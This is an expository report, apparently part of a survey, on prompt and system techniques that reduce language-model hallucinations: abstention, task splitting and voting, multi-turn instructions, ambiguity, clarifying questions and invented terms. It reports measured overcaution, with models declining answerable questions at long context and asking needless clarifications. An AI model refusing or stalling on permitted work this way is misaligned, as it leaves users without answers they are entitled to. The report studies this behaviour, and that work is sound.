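The simplest way to permit abstention is to add a sentence such as "If you don't know, say so." Few studies have directly compared the same prompt with and without such a sentence. Permission doesn't always work, since DeepSeek-V3 was given it and still produced three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. The better results described earlier came from prompts that went further and stated a penalty for errors.

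Abstaining lowers the error rate among a model's answers only if the model is more likely to decline questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If it is then allowed to abstain and declines 20 questions, 16 of which it would have got wrong, it loses 4 correct answers and is left with 66 right and 14 wrong. The error rate among its answers falls from 30% to 17.5%. If it declined 20 questions at random, it would get about 56 right and 24 wrong, which is fewer errors but still an error rate of about 30%.

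In Eliav's experiment with the fictional universe, models received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of text and were asked questions about it, some of which asked for facts that the text never gave. In 5,760 trials with these unanswerable questions, the models never invented an answer. But they also declined more of the questions that the text did answer as its length approached the limit of what they could handle. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 0% of the false statements at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 15.4% at 2,000 tokens and 78.8% at 512,000.

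Some of the perfect record on missing facts may reflect a general reluctance to answer, as Eliav acknowledges. In one format at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 answered only 40 of 60 ordinary questions correctly. About 15 of the other 20 replies said there was not enough information, although the answer was in the text. Eliav varied the length and format of the text but not whether the model was allowed to abstain. The experiment therefore shows how often a model can leave answerable questions unanswered, but not how much a prompt that permits abstention would contribute to this.

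Abstention can prevent both factuality and faithfulness errors when the model would otherwise guess at a fact that it hasn't learned or can't find in the context. It does little to prevent confident errors, such as repeating a widespread misconception.

The answer format also has to let the model abstain. Le Jeune and colleagues tested whether models could fill in the inputs of software tools from a user's request, and accuracy dropped most when the request left out a required value. If a tool needed a person's age and the user had not given it, models tended to make one up instead of not calling the tool. A developer who wants a model to abstain should therefore provide an explicit "unknown" option in every field that the user might leave empty, and check how often the model chooses it when the user has given the value.

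## Does splitting a task into separate steps reduce errors?

Narrowing a request reduces errors partly because the model does less of the work. Splitting a task into steps keeps all the work but spreads it over several model calls. Each call has fewer instructions to follow, and a person or program can check its result before the next call uses it.

Splitting a task also creates new ways to fail. Suppose one call extracts the key facts from the medical note in the first section, and another writes the letter from that extract alone. If the extract leaves out the penicillin allergy, the second call cannot restore it. If the extract gives the discharge date as 3 March instead of 8 March, a call that correctly calculates the X-ray's due date from it will still give 14 April instead of 19 April.

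### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive result from splitting a task into steps, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that had to write out the whole solution in one go rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks, and six disks need only 63 moves.

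The researchers' system, MAKER, uses separate model calls for every move. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The strategy is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt.

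For each move, MAKER collects answers from independent calls until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asks again. Individual calls were still occasionally wrong, but the solution MAKER assembled from the winning answers contained no errors.

### How voting lowers the error rate

Suppose that each call is right with probability p, that the calls are independent, and that all wrong answers are identical. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, there are k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout produces a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and multiplies the probability by ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so this factor is also the ratio of wrong results to right ones, and

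P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.9 and k = 3, the ratio is (0.1/0.9)³ = 1/729, so voting picks the wrong answer once in 730 steps, compared with once in 10 for a single call. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Error rate of one call | Error rate of a step, lead of 3 | Chance of a flawless solution, lead of 3 | Lead needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 730 | Practically 0 | 8 |
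| 1% | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% | 3 |

Voting requires few extra calls when single calls are already reliable. At an error rate of 0.1%, reaching a lead of three votes takes just over three calls per step on average, and a task a thousand times as long would need a lead only one vote larger. At an error rate of 10%, the required lead of eight votes takes about ten calls per step. Voting works better than the formula implies when wrong answers differ from one another, because they split the opposing vote.

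Voting works here because the steps are so small. A correct answer can only gain votes if separate calls return it. If each move is right 99% of the time, a call that makes 1,000 moves gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so two calls would almost never both be correct.

The rule to discard long answers came from observing that the error rate rose from about 0.1% to about 10% once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens. In one such answer, the model treated a disk that lay under another as free to move, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps whose first two votes were both wrong. This was the bigger benefit, because voting is most vulnerable to errors that coincide.

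### What repetition can guarantee

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to faithfulness errors in tasks where the answer is in the prompt and is clearly right or wrong. If each run is right with probability p, the chance that N independent runs are all wrong is (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the paper's three tests, a small Qwen model had to return the seventh word of a sentence, and did so correctly 33% of the time. At that rate, the chance that ten independent runs are all wrong is 1.8%.

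Even when at least one of the ten answers is guaranteed to be right, picking one at random gives only a 33% chance of a right answer, so Rautenberg and Schippkus add a judge that accepts or rejects each answer. Their judge accepted about 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. By their formula, 40% of the accepted answers in this test would still be wrong. If each accepted answer must also be accepted in a majority of 17 further verdicts, the share of wrong answers drops to 0.8%.

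The measured rates matched the formulas, but this was almost guaranteed because the judge's mistakes were independent by design. The judge was a program that took the true label and flipped it at random a quarter of the time. A model judge that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept it again, in which case 17 verdicts are little more reliable than one.

### When the runs share a mistake

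The same problem affects voting on answers. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on 98 out of 100 questions, but has learned something false about the other two and is right only 20% of the time on those. Its overall error rate is 2.6%. Someone who used that average in the voting formula, with a lead of three, would expect one error in about 54,000 questions.

The actual error rate is about one in 51. Voting almost eliminates errors on the 98 ordinary questions. On the other two, the wrong answer is four times as common as the right one, so the right answer wins only 1.5% of the time. Voting therefore does worse on these questions than a single call would, and the near-unanimous result makes the wrong answer look reliable.

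MAKER came close to this situation at step 10,241, which needed 18 rounds of voting. The model kept reading the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and made an illegal move. The wrong answers contained the same move but described the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes, and the right answer eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues don't know why a few steps were so much harder. They suggest rewording the prompt or using a wider variety of models to make shared errors less likely. Rewording only helps if the error depends on the wording, so it would not have helped with the model that chose tetracycline for a pregnant patient however the options were ordered.

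### A model's own errors as context

MAKER doesn't show each call the reasoning behind earlier ones, whereas in an ordinary conversation the model rereads everything it has written. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's past mistakes affect later steps. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained the plan and all the necessary facts.

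Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, so that an earlier error did not count again. Accuracy by this measure fell too, so the model was making new mistakes more often as the task went on.

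To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted a chosen share of wrong answers into the conversation history and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Smaller models also lost accuracy when every earlier answer was correct, so part of the decline came from length alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

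Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in their context. They also suggest that the models work out each turn afresh because the chat history leaves out their earlier reasoning. The experiment covered only one family of reasoning models, so the result may not hold for others. For models without reasoning, removing old turns reduced the effect, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

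This result seems to conflict with the biographies in the previous section, where a false date of birth hardly affected later sentences. One likely difference is repetition. A running total can give the model up to 99 examples of bad arithmetic in the same format it is about to use, while each biography contained only one altered sentence, about a different fact.

Reasoning also reduces the need to split. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single call and still be right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add no more than six. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. A developer who split such a task into groups of five for an older model may no longer gain anything from splitting it. Majority voting only slightly increased how many numbers a model could add. This is consistent with the million-step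 result, where the votes were on single moves.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Many users split a task without meaning to, by mentioning one requirement at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions from existing tests and cut them into pieces. One instruction describes Jay, who wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. In the cut-up version, another model plays the user, first asking how long Jay needs and then giving the details in separate messages.

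A model told only about the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 may answer "three hours". When the user then mentions the melting, the model has to discard that answer and work out the correct one, five hours. The models often failed to do this. They answered before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier answers. If a model treats an assumption the user never stated as part of the request, it makes a faithfulness error. However, the experiment scored only the finished work and did not count hallucinations.

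Across six kinds of task, including code, arithmetic and summaries, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages. When the same pieces appeared as a list in a single prompt, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the loss. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks, including scores for two attempted remedies.

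| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one prompt | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| List of pieces, one prompt | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with all pieces repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Repeating the full instruction at the end recovers only about half of the loss. The model's earlier attempts are still in the context, so Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to gather all the requirements into one instruction, then starting a new conversation with that instruction.

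The translation test distinguishes the effect of dividing a request from the effect of dividing the work. The user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything it had received so far. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini did worse than when it had the whole document at the start. Each new pair of sentences added work but left the earlier translation valid, whereas the detail about melting in the snowball problem changes the whole answer. The automatic score compares overlapping words and is poor at detecting inconsistencies across a document, so a small loss in quality could have gone unnoticed.

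The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, possibly because their replies were a third longer and left room for more assumptions. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), reports that warning the model about incomplete instructions raised scores by only about 1%. It also notes that the scoring favoured the conversations, since a model got credit for its best answer in any turn but had only one attempt at the single prompt.

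### Whether newer models still lose track

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee that gave the study an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, discussed this weakness but judged that the conclusions still applied to the best models. A rerun by Laban's team supports that judgement. The loss had shrunk from 39% to 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

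Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss varied a lot between models and tasks, and models that did better with a complete prompt did not always hold up better in conversation. The researchers then replayed the conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." This raised final scores by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller controlled sample, the gain was 0.069, and it was almost the same (0.068) when the replacements were as long as the original replies. The content of the old replies therefore lowered scores somewhat, regardless of their length.

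Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these would have improved by chance on a second attempt, because the researchers had picked conversations with poor results and tried about six replacements in each. Editing did improve Qwen3-14B conversations more than replaying them unedited, but most single replacements changed nothing.

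Other experiments suggest that the loss comes mainly from habit. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small open models to wait or ask for missing details, then to match the answers they gave when they had the full instruction. On arithmetic problems spread over several messages, the trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-prompt scores. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that the loss also shrank when a separate component first rewrote the user's messages as one explicit instruction, with the main model unchanged.

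Gathering the requirements only partly helps when users change their minds. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 when users withdrew or replaced more requirements. Supplying the correct final requirements helped, but models still did worse than when they received the task in a single message.

### When a split helps

The experiments point to three conditions for a useful split.

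**Someone or something can check each step.** Tests can check a piece of code, and a search can confirm that a quotation occurs in a document. The lists of film reviews in the previous section also look suitable for splitting. Models judged every review correctly on its own but lost count in long lists, so a developer could use one call per review and add up the results with ordinary code. Without a check, an early error may carry over into later steps.

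**Each call receives everything relevant to its step.** In the medical example, the call that writes the letter should get the original note as well as the extract. If the user has added requirements along the way, each call needs the final version of every requirement that applies to it, without the abandoned drafts. MAKER could keep its prompts short because the position of the disks and the previous move determine the next move, but few documents can be summarized that compactly.

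Voting across repeated calls assumes that their errors are independent. Separate conversations keep one call's mistakes out of another's context, but an error that comes from the model itself can still recur in every call. Before relying on votes, a developer can run a sample of steps several times and count how often the same wrong answer comes back.

Factual writing often meets none of these conditions. A program can count votes on puzzle moves by exact comparison because each move has one correct form, but two accurate biographies may not share a sentence. Grouping answers by meaning would require a model as judge, which would make its own errors. The models were also given a strategy for the puzzle, whereas a writer has to decide what to include, and voting on the sentences in a summary won't reveal that they all omit a fact such as an allergy. Meyerson and colleagues let models devise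 their own steps in a preliminary test on multiplication, where answers are as easy to compare as puzzle moves. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

Splitting a task also can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but repeated calls may reveal that the fact is missing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so a system that abstains when no answer is clearly more frequent than the others would have stated none of them.

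## Does making terms unambiguous reduce errors?

Splitting a task doesn't help if the model misinterprets a word in the request. Four vocabulary problems can lead to a false or useless answer.

| Problem | Example | Typical result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A term has several senses | "DX" in a fault report | Faithfulness error | Define the term in the context |
| A question or name fits several things | "Who played Annie?" | A true answer to a different question | State the intended reading, or let the model ask |
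| A term refers to nothing | An invented laboratory test | Factuality error | Warn the model, or look the term up |
| A doubtful request sounds routine | "For our internal docs, write…" | Factuality error | First ask whether the thing exists |

### A wrong sense of "DX"

Freeman and colleagues, who work for a manufacturer of heating and cooling equipment, tested a model on a fault report from a building's ventilation system. The report uses 20 abbreviations in nine sentences. One sentence records that a "DX coil lockout event" occurred 20 minutes before an air temperature began to drift.

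In refrigeration, DX stands for direct expansion. Refrigerant evaporates inside the coil and cools the air that passes over it, so a lockout means that this cooling has stopped. In medical notes, Dx stands for diagnosis. A model that used the medical sense could reply that the controller had paused the coil for a diagnostic test, that the coil was in good order, and that the technician should wait for the test to finish. This hypothetical reply sounds plausible, but a technician who followed it would leave the fault unrepaired. It is a faithfulness error because it treats the cooling failure reported in the prompt as part of a test.

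Freeman and colleagues saw this happen in a live system. The model interpreted abbreviations such as AHU (air handling unit) and MAT (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next, and its diagnoses often referred to the wrong component. They don't report how often this happened, but even rare misreadings could affect many answers. If each answer involved 20 abbreviations and the model read each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would misread at least one in 18% of its answers. The true figure may well be lower, since the neighbouring terms all indicate that the subject is ventilation.

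A simple formula shows how much a definition can achieve. Let q be the probability that the model takes the intended sense, and a the probability that it then answers correctly. If the wrong sense never leads to the right answer,

P(right) = q · a

Suppose a model interprets the terms in a question correctly 90% of the time, and answers 60% of those questions correctly. If it gets every misread question wrong, its overall accuracy is 54%. A perfect glossary would raise the first figure to 100% and overall accuracy to 60%. The other 40% of answers would still be wrong, because they depend on facts or reasoning that the definitions don't contain.

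The fault report has an example of such a fact. It includes a question about how the DX lockout relates to the rise in MAT, which the glossary expands to "Mixed Air Temperature". The mixed-air sensor normally sits upstream of the cooling coil, where air returning from the rooms meets outside air. A failed coil therefore warms the mixed air only indirectly, by letting the rooms heat up. A model can expand the abbreviation correctly and still explain the fault wrongly if it lacks information about where the sensor sits.

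### Abbreviation dictionaries

When an abbreviation is used only within one company, the model lacks its meaning, and a definition supplies it. For *Ask-EDA* (2024), an assistant for chip designers at IBM, five experts compiled a dictionary of 249 abbreviations and wrote fuller descriptions for 148 of them. About three quarters of the abbreviations were specific to the company.

When a designer asks a question, the program searches the company's documents for relevant passages. It then checks the question and the passages for exact matches with dictionary entries. For each match, it adds a line to the prompt stating what the abbreviation "is usually short for", and adds the description if there is one. These lines go between the passages and the question.

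Because the lookup follows the search, it also catches abbreviations that appear only in the retrieved passages. But the search uses the unexpanded question, so an ambiguous abbreviation may retrieve the wrong documents, leaving the model with a correct definition and irrelevant text. A system could also expand abbreviations before the search, which would avoid this problem if it picked the right expansions.

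There is little controlled evidence that glossaries reduce errors. The trial by Freeman and colleagues, discussed in a later section, used a single query and the same model as judge. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) provides indirect support. It tested models of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation and found that adding detail to the task description could reduce hallucinations, especially in professional domains. A glossary adds detail, but this result doesn't show how much definitions contribute on their own.

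### Questions with several right answers

Some questions are unclear even though every word in them is familiar. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" depends on the country. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) traces research on such questions to AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset. Its creators found that over half of the questions in an earlier collection had several plausible answers, and rewrote each of these as a set of precise questions. ASQA, a 2022 successor, paired the questions with long answers that cover several readings.

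*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a *condition* to each answer, meaning the circumstances under which it is correct. Its example is "Who was the king of England in 1688?" It gives James II for the period before the Glorious Revolution and William III for the period from December 1688. The second answer is wrong even though the condition makes the question precise, because William and his wife Mary became joint monarchs in February 1689 by modern reckoning. People at the time still dated that month to 1688, because the English year began on 25 March, so the question is ambiguous, but for a different reason.

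The dataset has 200 ambiguous questions, each with 20 Wikipedia passages. Models performed 20% better than with ordinary retrieval when they worked out the conditions before answering, and supplying the conditions added another 5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the model consider different readings. A user can request this without knowing the readings. The scores combine qualities such as factual accuracy, clarity and reliable citations, so the gain does not measure a fall in the hallucination rate. GPT-4o drafted the reference conditions and answers, and people then checked them. This may favour GPT-4o and models that write like it.

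### What precise wording leaves unsolved

Su and Cardie compared ambiguous questions with precise versions of the same questions. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. The ambiguous questions had 2,460 precise rewrites in total. The table shows how often five of the ten models they tested answered correctly from stored knowledge.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Precise rewrites | Every rewrite of a question right |
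|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.4% | 55.4% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.7% | 36.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% | 18.5% | 3.3% |

Precise wording hardly changed the accuracy of the stronger models and lowered that of the weaker ones. The drop doesn't mean that precise wording does harm, because a model can answer an ambiguous question in whichever reading it knows best, while the rewrites also ask about the obscure readings. The strongest models still failed on about 45% of the precise questions. Unclear wording can't explain most of those failures, which depend largely on *a* in the formula above rather than *q*.

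TrapQA, described earlier, supports the same point from another direction, since models picked the wrong scientist even when the description ruled that person out.

### Guessing, covering every reading or asking

A model given an ambiguous question can guess which reading the user means, answer every reading, or ask the user to clarify. Suppose a question has four readings, the model answers each correctly 55% of the time, and it guesses the intended reading correctly half the time.

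| Strategy | Chance of a correct answer to the intended question | Average number of false answers | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess one reading | 27.5% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Answer all four | 55% | 1.8 | 0 |
| Ask, then answer | 55% | 0.45 | 1 |

A guess has another 27.5% chance of being a true answer to a question the user didn't ask. Under the definitions in the first section, this is neither a factuality error nor a faithfulness error, but Li and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't notice the mismatch may well regard it as a hallucination. The model can limit the damage with a few words that state which interpretation it chose ("in the 1982 film, …").

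Answering every reading removes the mismatch but gives the model more chances to make an error. In the test by Su and Cardie, even the best model answered every reading correctly for only about a fifth of the ambiguous questions. Asking the user which reading they meant looks best in the table, but it works only if the model can tell when a question is ambiguous and the user is willing to reply.

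### Whether models notice ambiguity

In ordinary question answering, the models rarely asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9%, but it also did so on 5.4% of the clear ones. When retrieved passages were in the context, its rates fell to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and 0.5% on clear ones.

Su and Cardie argue that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it, because they label many ambiguous questions correctly when told to judge whether a question is ambiguous. GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 51.8% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two, labelling 69.7% of the ambiguous questions and 68.2% of the clear ones as ambiguous. Some of the "clear" questions may be ambiguous in ways that the people who labelled the data missed, but the models still seem worse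 at detecting ambiguity than the paper's title implies.

Using such judgements to trigger clarifying questions would annoy many users. If 10% of questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 at these rates would ask 54 of every 100 users for clarification, and 47 of those requests would be unnecessary.

Newer models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions in which models carried out long office tasks as autonomous agents. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions successfully (3%, compared with 11%), though the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to their questions.

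Timing may also matter. Information about the goal of a task was most useful when given about 10% of the way through, but GPT-5.2 asked its first question at 43% on average and Claude at 50%. By then an agent has done much of its work on an assumption. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that most models, particularly smaller ones, ask too few questions as a conversation gets longer.

### When a clarifying question helps

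*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions for a worthwhile clarifying question: the model's direct answer would have been wrong; the question is relevant and the user can answer it; the model couldn't have found the right answer without the user's reply; and the model knows the answer to the clarified question. For example, learning that the user means the 1999 film doesn't help if the model doesn't know who played Annie in it.

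Models sometimes invent an ambiguity. If a model gives different answers because it is guessing, it may explain the variation by supposing that the question has several meanings. DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, could in principle have asked which Adam Kalai the user meant, but the user's reply would not have supplied the date. When a model lacks a fact, it should abstain, because a clarifying question would hide the gap.

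An agent that asks good clarifying questions can get better results on tasks that leave out necessary details. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that allowing a moderate number of questions raised the average success rate from about 15% to over 21%. Allowing too many was counterproductive because the exchanges distracted the agent.

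Choosing the right questions matters more than asking many. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions about programming tasks, rewarding those that affect success and that users can realistically answer. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The experiments measured completed tasks, so they don't show how many hallucinations the questions prevented.

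### Terms that refer to nothing

A term can also be clear but refer to nothing real. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and others at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested language models with 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, the invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin", a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" and "Helkand Disease", which one model described as a rare genetic disorder that causes intestinal malabsorption.

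Medical Economics (2025) reports that the six models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to about 83% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 53%, and a warning in the prompt lowered its rate to 23%. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues then repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025).

| Model | Adopted the invented detail, no warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
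| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

Without the warning, GPT-5 was more easily misled than GPT-4o, but with the warning it was less easily misled. This may be because GPT-5 follows its prompt more closely, whether the prompt contains a false premise or an instruction to doubt such premises.

These are factuality errors, and the usual remedy for faithfulness errors, telling the model to rely only on the supplied case, would not reduce them. If anything, it would encourage the model to accept "serum neurostatin", because the case mentions it.

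The figures don't show whether the warning also made the models doubt real but obscure terms. This matters because invented terms are presumably rare in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases contain one. At GPT-5's rates, the warning would prevent about 6 errors. If it also made the model reject a real term in 1% of the other 990 cases, it would cause about 10 new ones. A developer should test the warning on obscure real terms as well as invented ones.

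In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models in late May and early June 2026, without search or other tools. Forty-five of the questions contained something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious brace system listed among real ones. The share of answers to these questions that expressed uncertainty ranged from 8.9% for Llama 3.3 to 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. A program detected uncertainty by searching for set phrases, so an answer counted as uncertain did not necessarily reject the false term.

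The researchers classed 26.7% of all answers to these 45 questions as errors that could change a patient's treatment, compared with 1.8% for the other questions. Part of this difference comes from their scoring rules, because an answer could count as describing a fabricated treatment protocol only if the question contained a fabrication. A fairer comparison, between two kinds of question with false terms, found such errors in 29.0% of answers when the invented thing was the subject of the question and 24.8% when it was a detail in an otherwise realistic question. A user who mentions a wrong name in passing is therefore about as likely to get such an error as one who asks about it directly.

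### Invented names in code

Software allows a clearer test because public registries list which packages exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 models with downloadable weights on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some requests named fictional packages, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The models wrote code based on the false premise in 54% of responses and refused in 31%.

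The models treated nonexistent packages as real 94% of the time when the packages were said to be from npm, the main JavaScript registry. The rate was 87% for Rust, 63% for Python and 33% for Java. Misspelled versions of real names misled the models only 14% of the time. A model can match a misspelling to a similar name it has learned, but it has nothing to correct in a plausible new name such as "dotenv-vault-lite", which 16 of the 17 models accepted. Even MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest overall error rate, attributed another fictional package to Microsoft.

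The consequences can be worse than broken code, because an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malware. A glossary can't guard against this by itself. If a term is missing from the list, that may mean only that nobody added it. The list has to be complete, as a package registry is, and the model or a program has to treat any name outside it as suspect. (A later section describes a test with an approved list of tool names.)

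Checking names against a registry would catch most of these errors, but not all. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the code used only real components, but the model wrote in a comment or explanation that it was using the nonexistent one.

### Requests that sound routine

The wording around a request can affect whether the model questions it. Dasu and colleagues wrapped each programming request in one of ten phrasings. The table shows the share of hallucinated responses across all 17 models.

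| Phrasing | Requests | Hallucination rate (responses) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| For internal documentation | 23 | 0.64 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Modernising a service | 26 | 0.63 | 0.51–0.75 |
| "Here's a task" | 31 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Bare command | 30 | 0.58 | 0.48–0.68 |
| "My tech lead asked me to" | 29 | 0.56 | 0.47–0.65 |
| "I'm on a deadline" | 24 | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |
| "Let's pair on this" | 24 | 0.50 | 0.38–0.62 |
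| "How can I…?" | 21 | 0.49 | 0.38–0.60 |
| "Quick question, how do I…?" | 30 | 0.44 | 0.33–0.54 |
| "I'm learning…" | 32 | 0.43 | 0.32–0.53 |

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models comply more readily when a task sounds like approved work than when it sounds like an open question. Social pressure doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since the phrasings that mention a deadline or a tech lead had middling compliance rates. The researchers estimate that compliance was 21 percentage points higher with the documentation phrasing than with the two lowest phrasings, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34.

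That interval makes the effect look more certain than it is. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so the groups contain different requests, and some requests were much harder than others. The intervals in the table correspond to a standard error of about 5.5 points for each phrasing. Even if the ten phrasings made no difference, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 17 points apart. However, the order remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, and the three phrasings closest to a question have the three lowest rates. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require putting every request in every phrasing.

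Earlier, *The Dawn After the Dark* had found that models hallucinated less on questions that were easier to read and used more formal and specific language. In the code test, however, a casual "quick question" did better than a request for documentation. Both findings may be right, because formal wording can make an answerable question clearer but can also make an impossible one look more legitimate.

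A user who is unsure whether something exists can ask about that separately before requesting code or advice that depends on it. This follows from the pattern in the table, but the experiment did not test it. A model that has invented a package may also confirm that the package exists, so checking a registry or reference work is safer.

### The costs of definitions and questions

Definitions take up space and attention. In one of the glossary runs by Freeman and colleagues, the model's answer focused on explaining terms and neglected repair recommendations. They then added a separate call that selects only the terms that occur in the query. All 20 glossary terms occur in their fault report, so perfect selection would leave the glossary unchanged. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm irrelevant definitions do, or whether selecting terms helps. The call may also miss a term that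 needs defining.

A wrong entry is more dangerous than an irrelevant one. The same glossary defines SP as "Setpoint", which suits the fault report, but ventilation engineers also use SP for static pressure, the pressure of air in a duct. If "SP is low" referred to static pressure, a model without a glossary might read it correctly most of the time. With this entry, it would probably make the same mistake on every run. This would be a factuality error that is faithful to the context, like the macrolide sentence in the medical note.

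An entry is safer if it specifies where each meaning applies, as in "SP means setpoint in control messages and static pressure in duct readings." The phrase "is usually short for" in *Ask-EDA* also leaves some room for the model to use another meaning when the surrounding text supports it.

Clarifying questions take the user's time. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, flags three faults: repeating a question, asking for something the task already states, and asking three or more questions for little improvement. A developer can count the first two from conversation logs.

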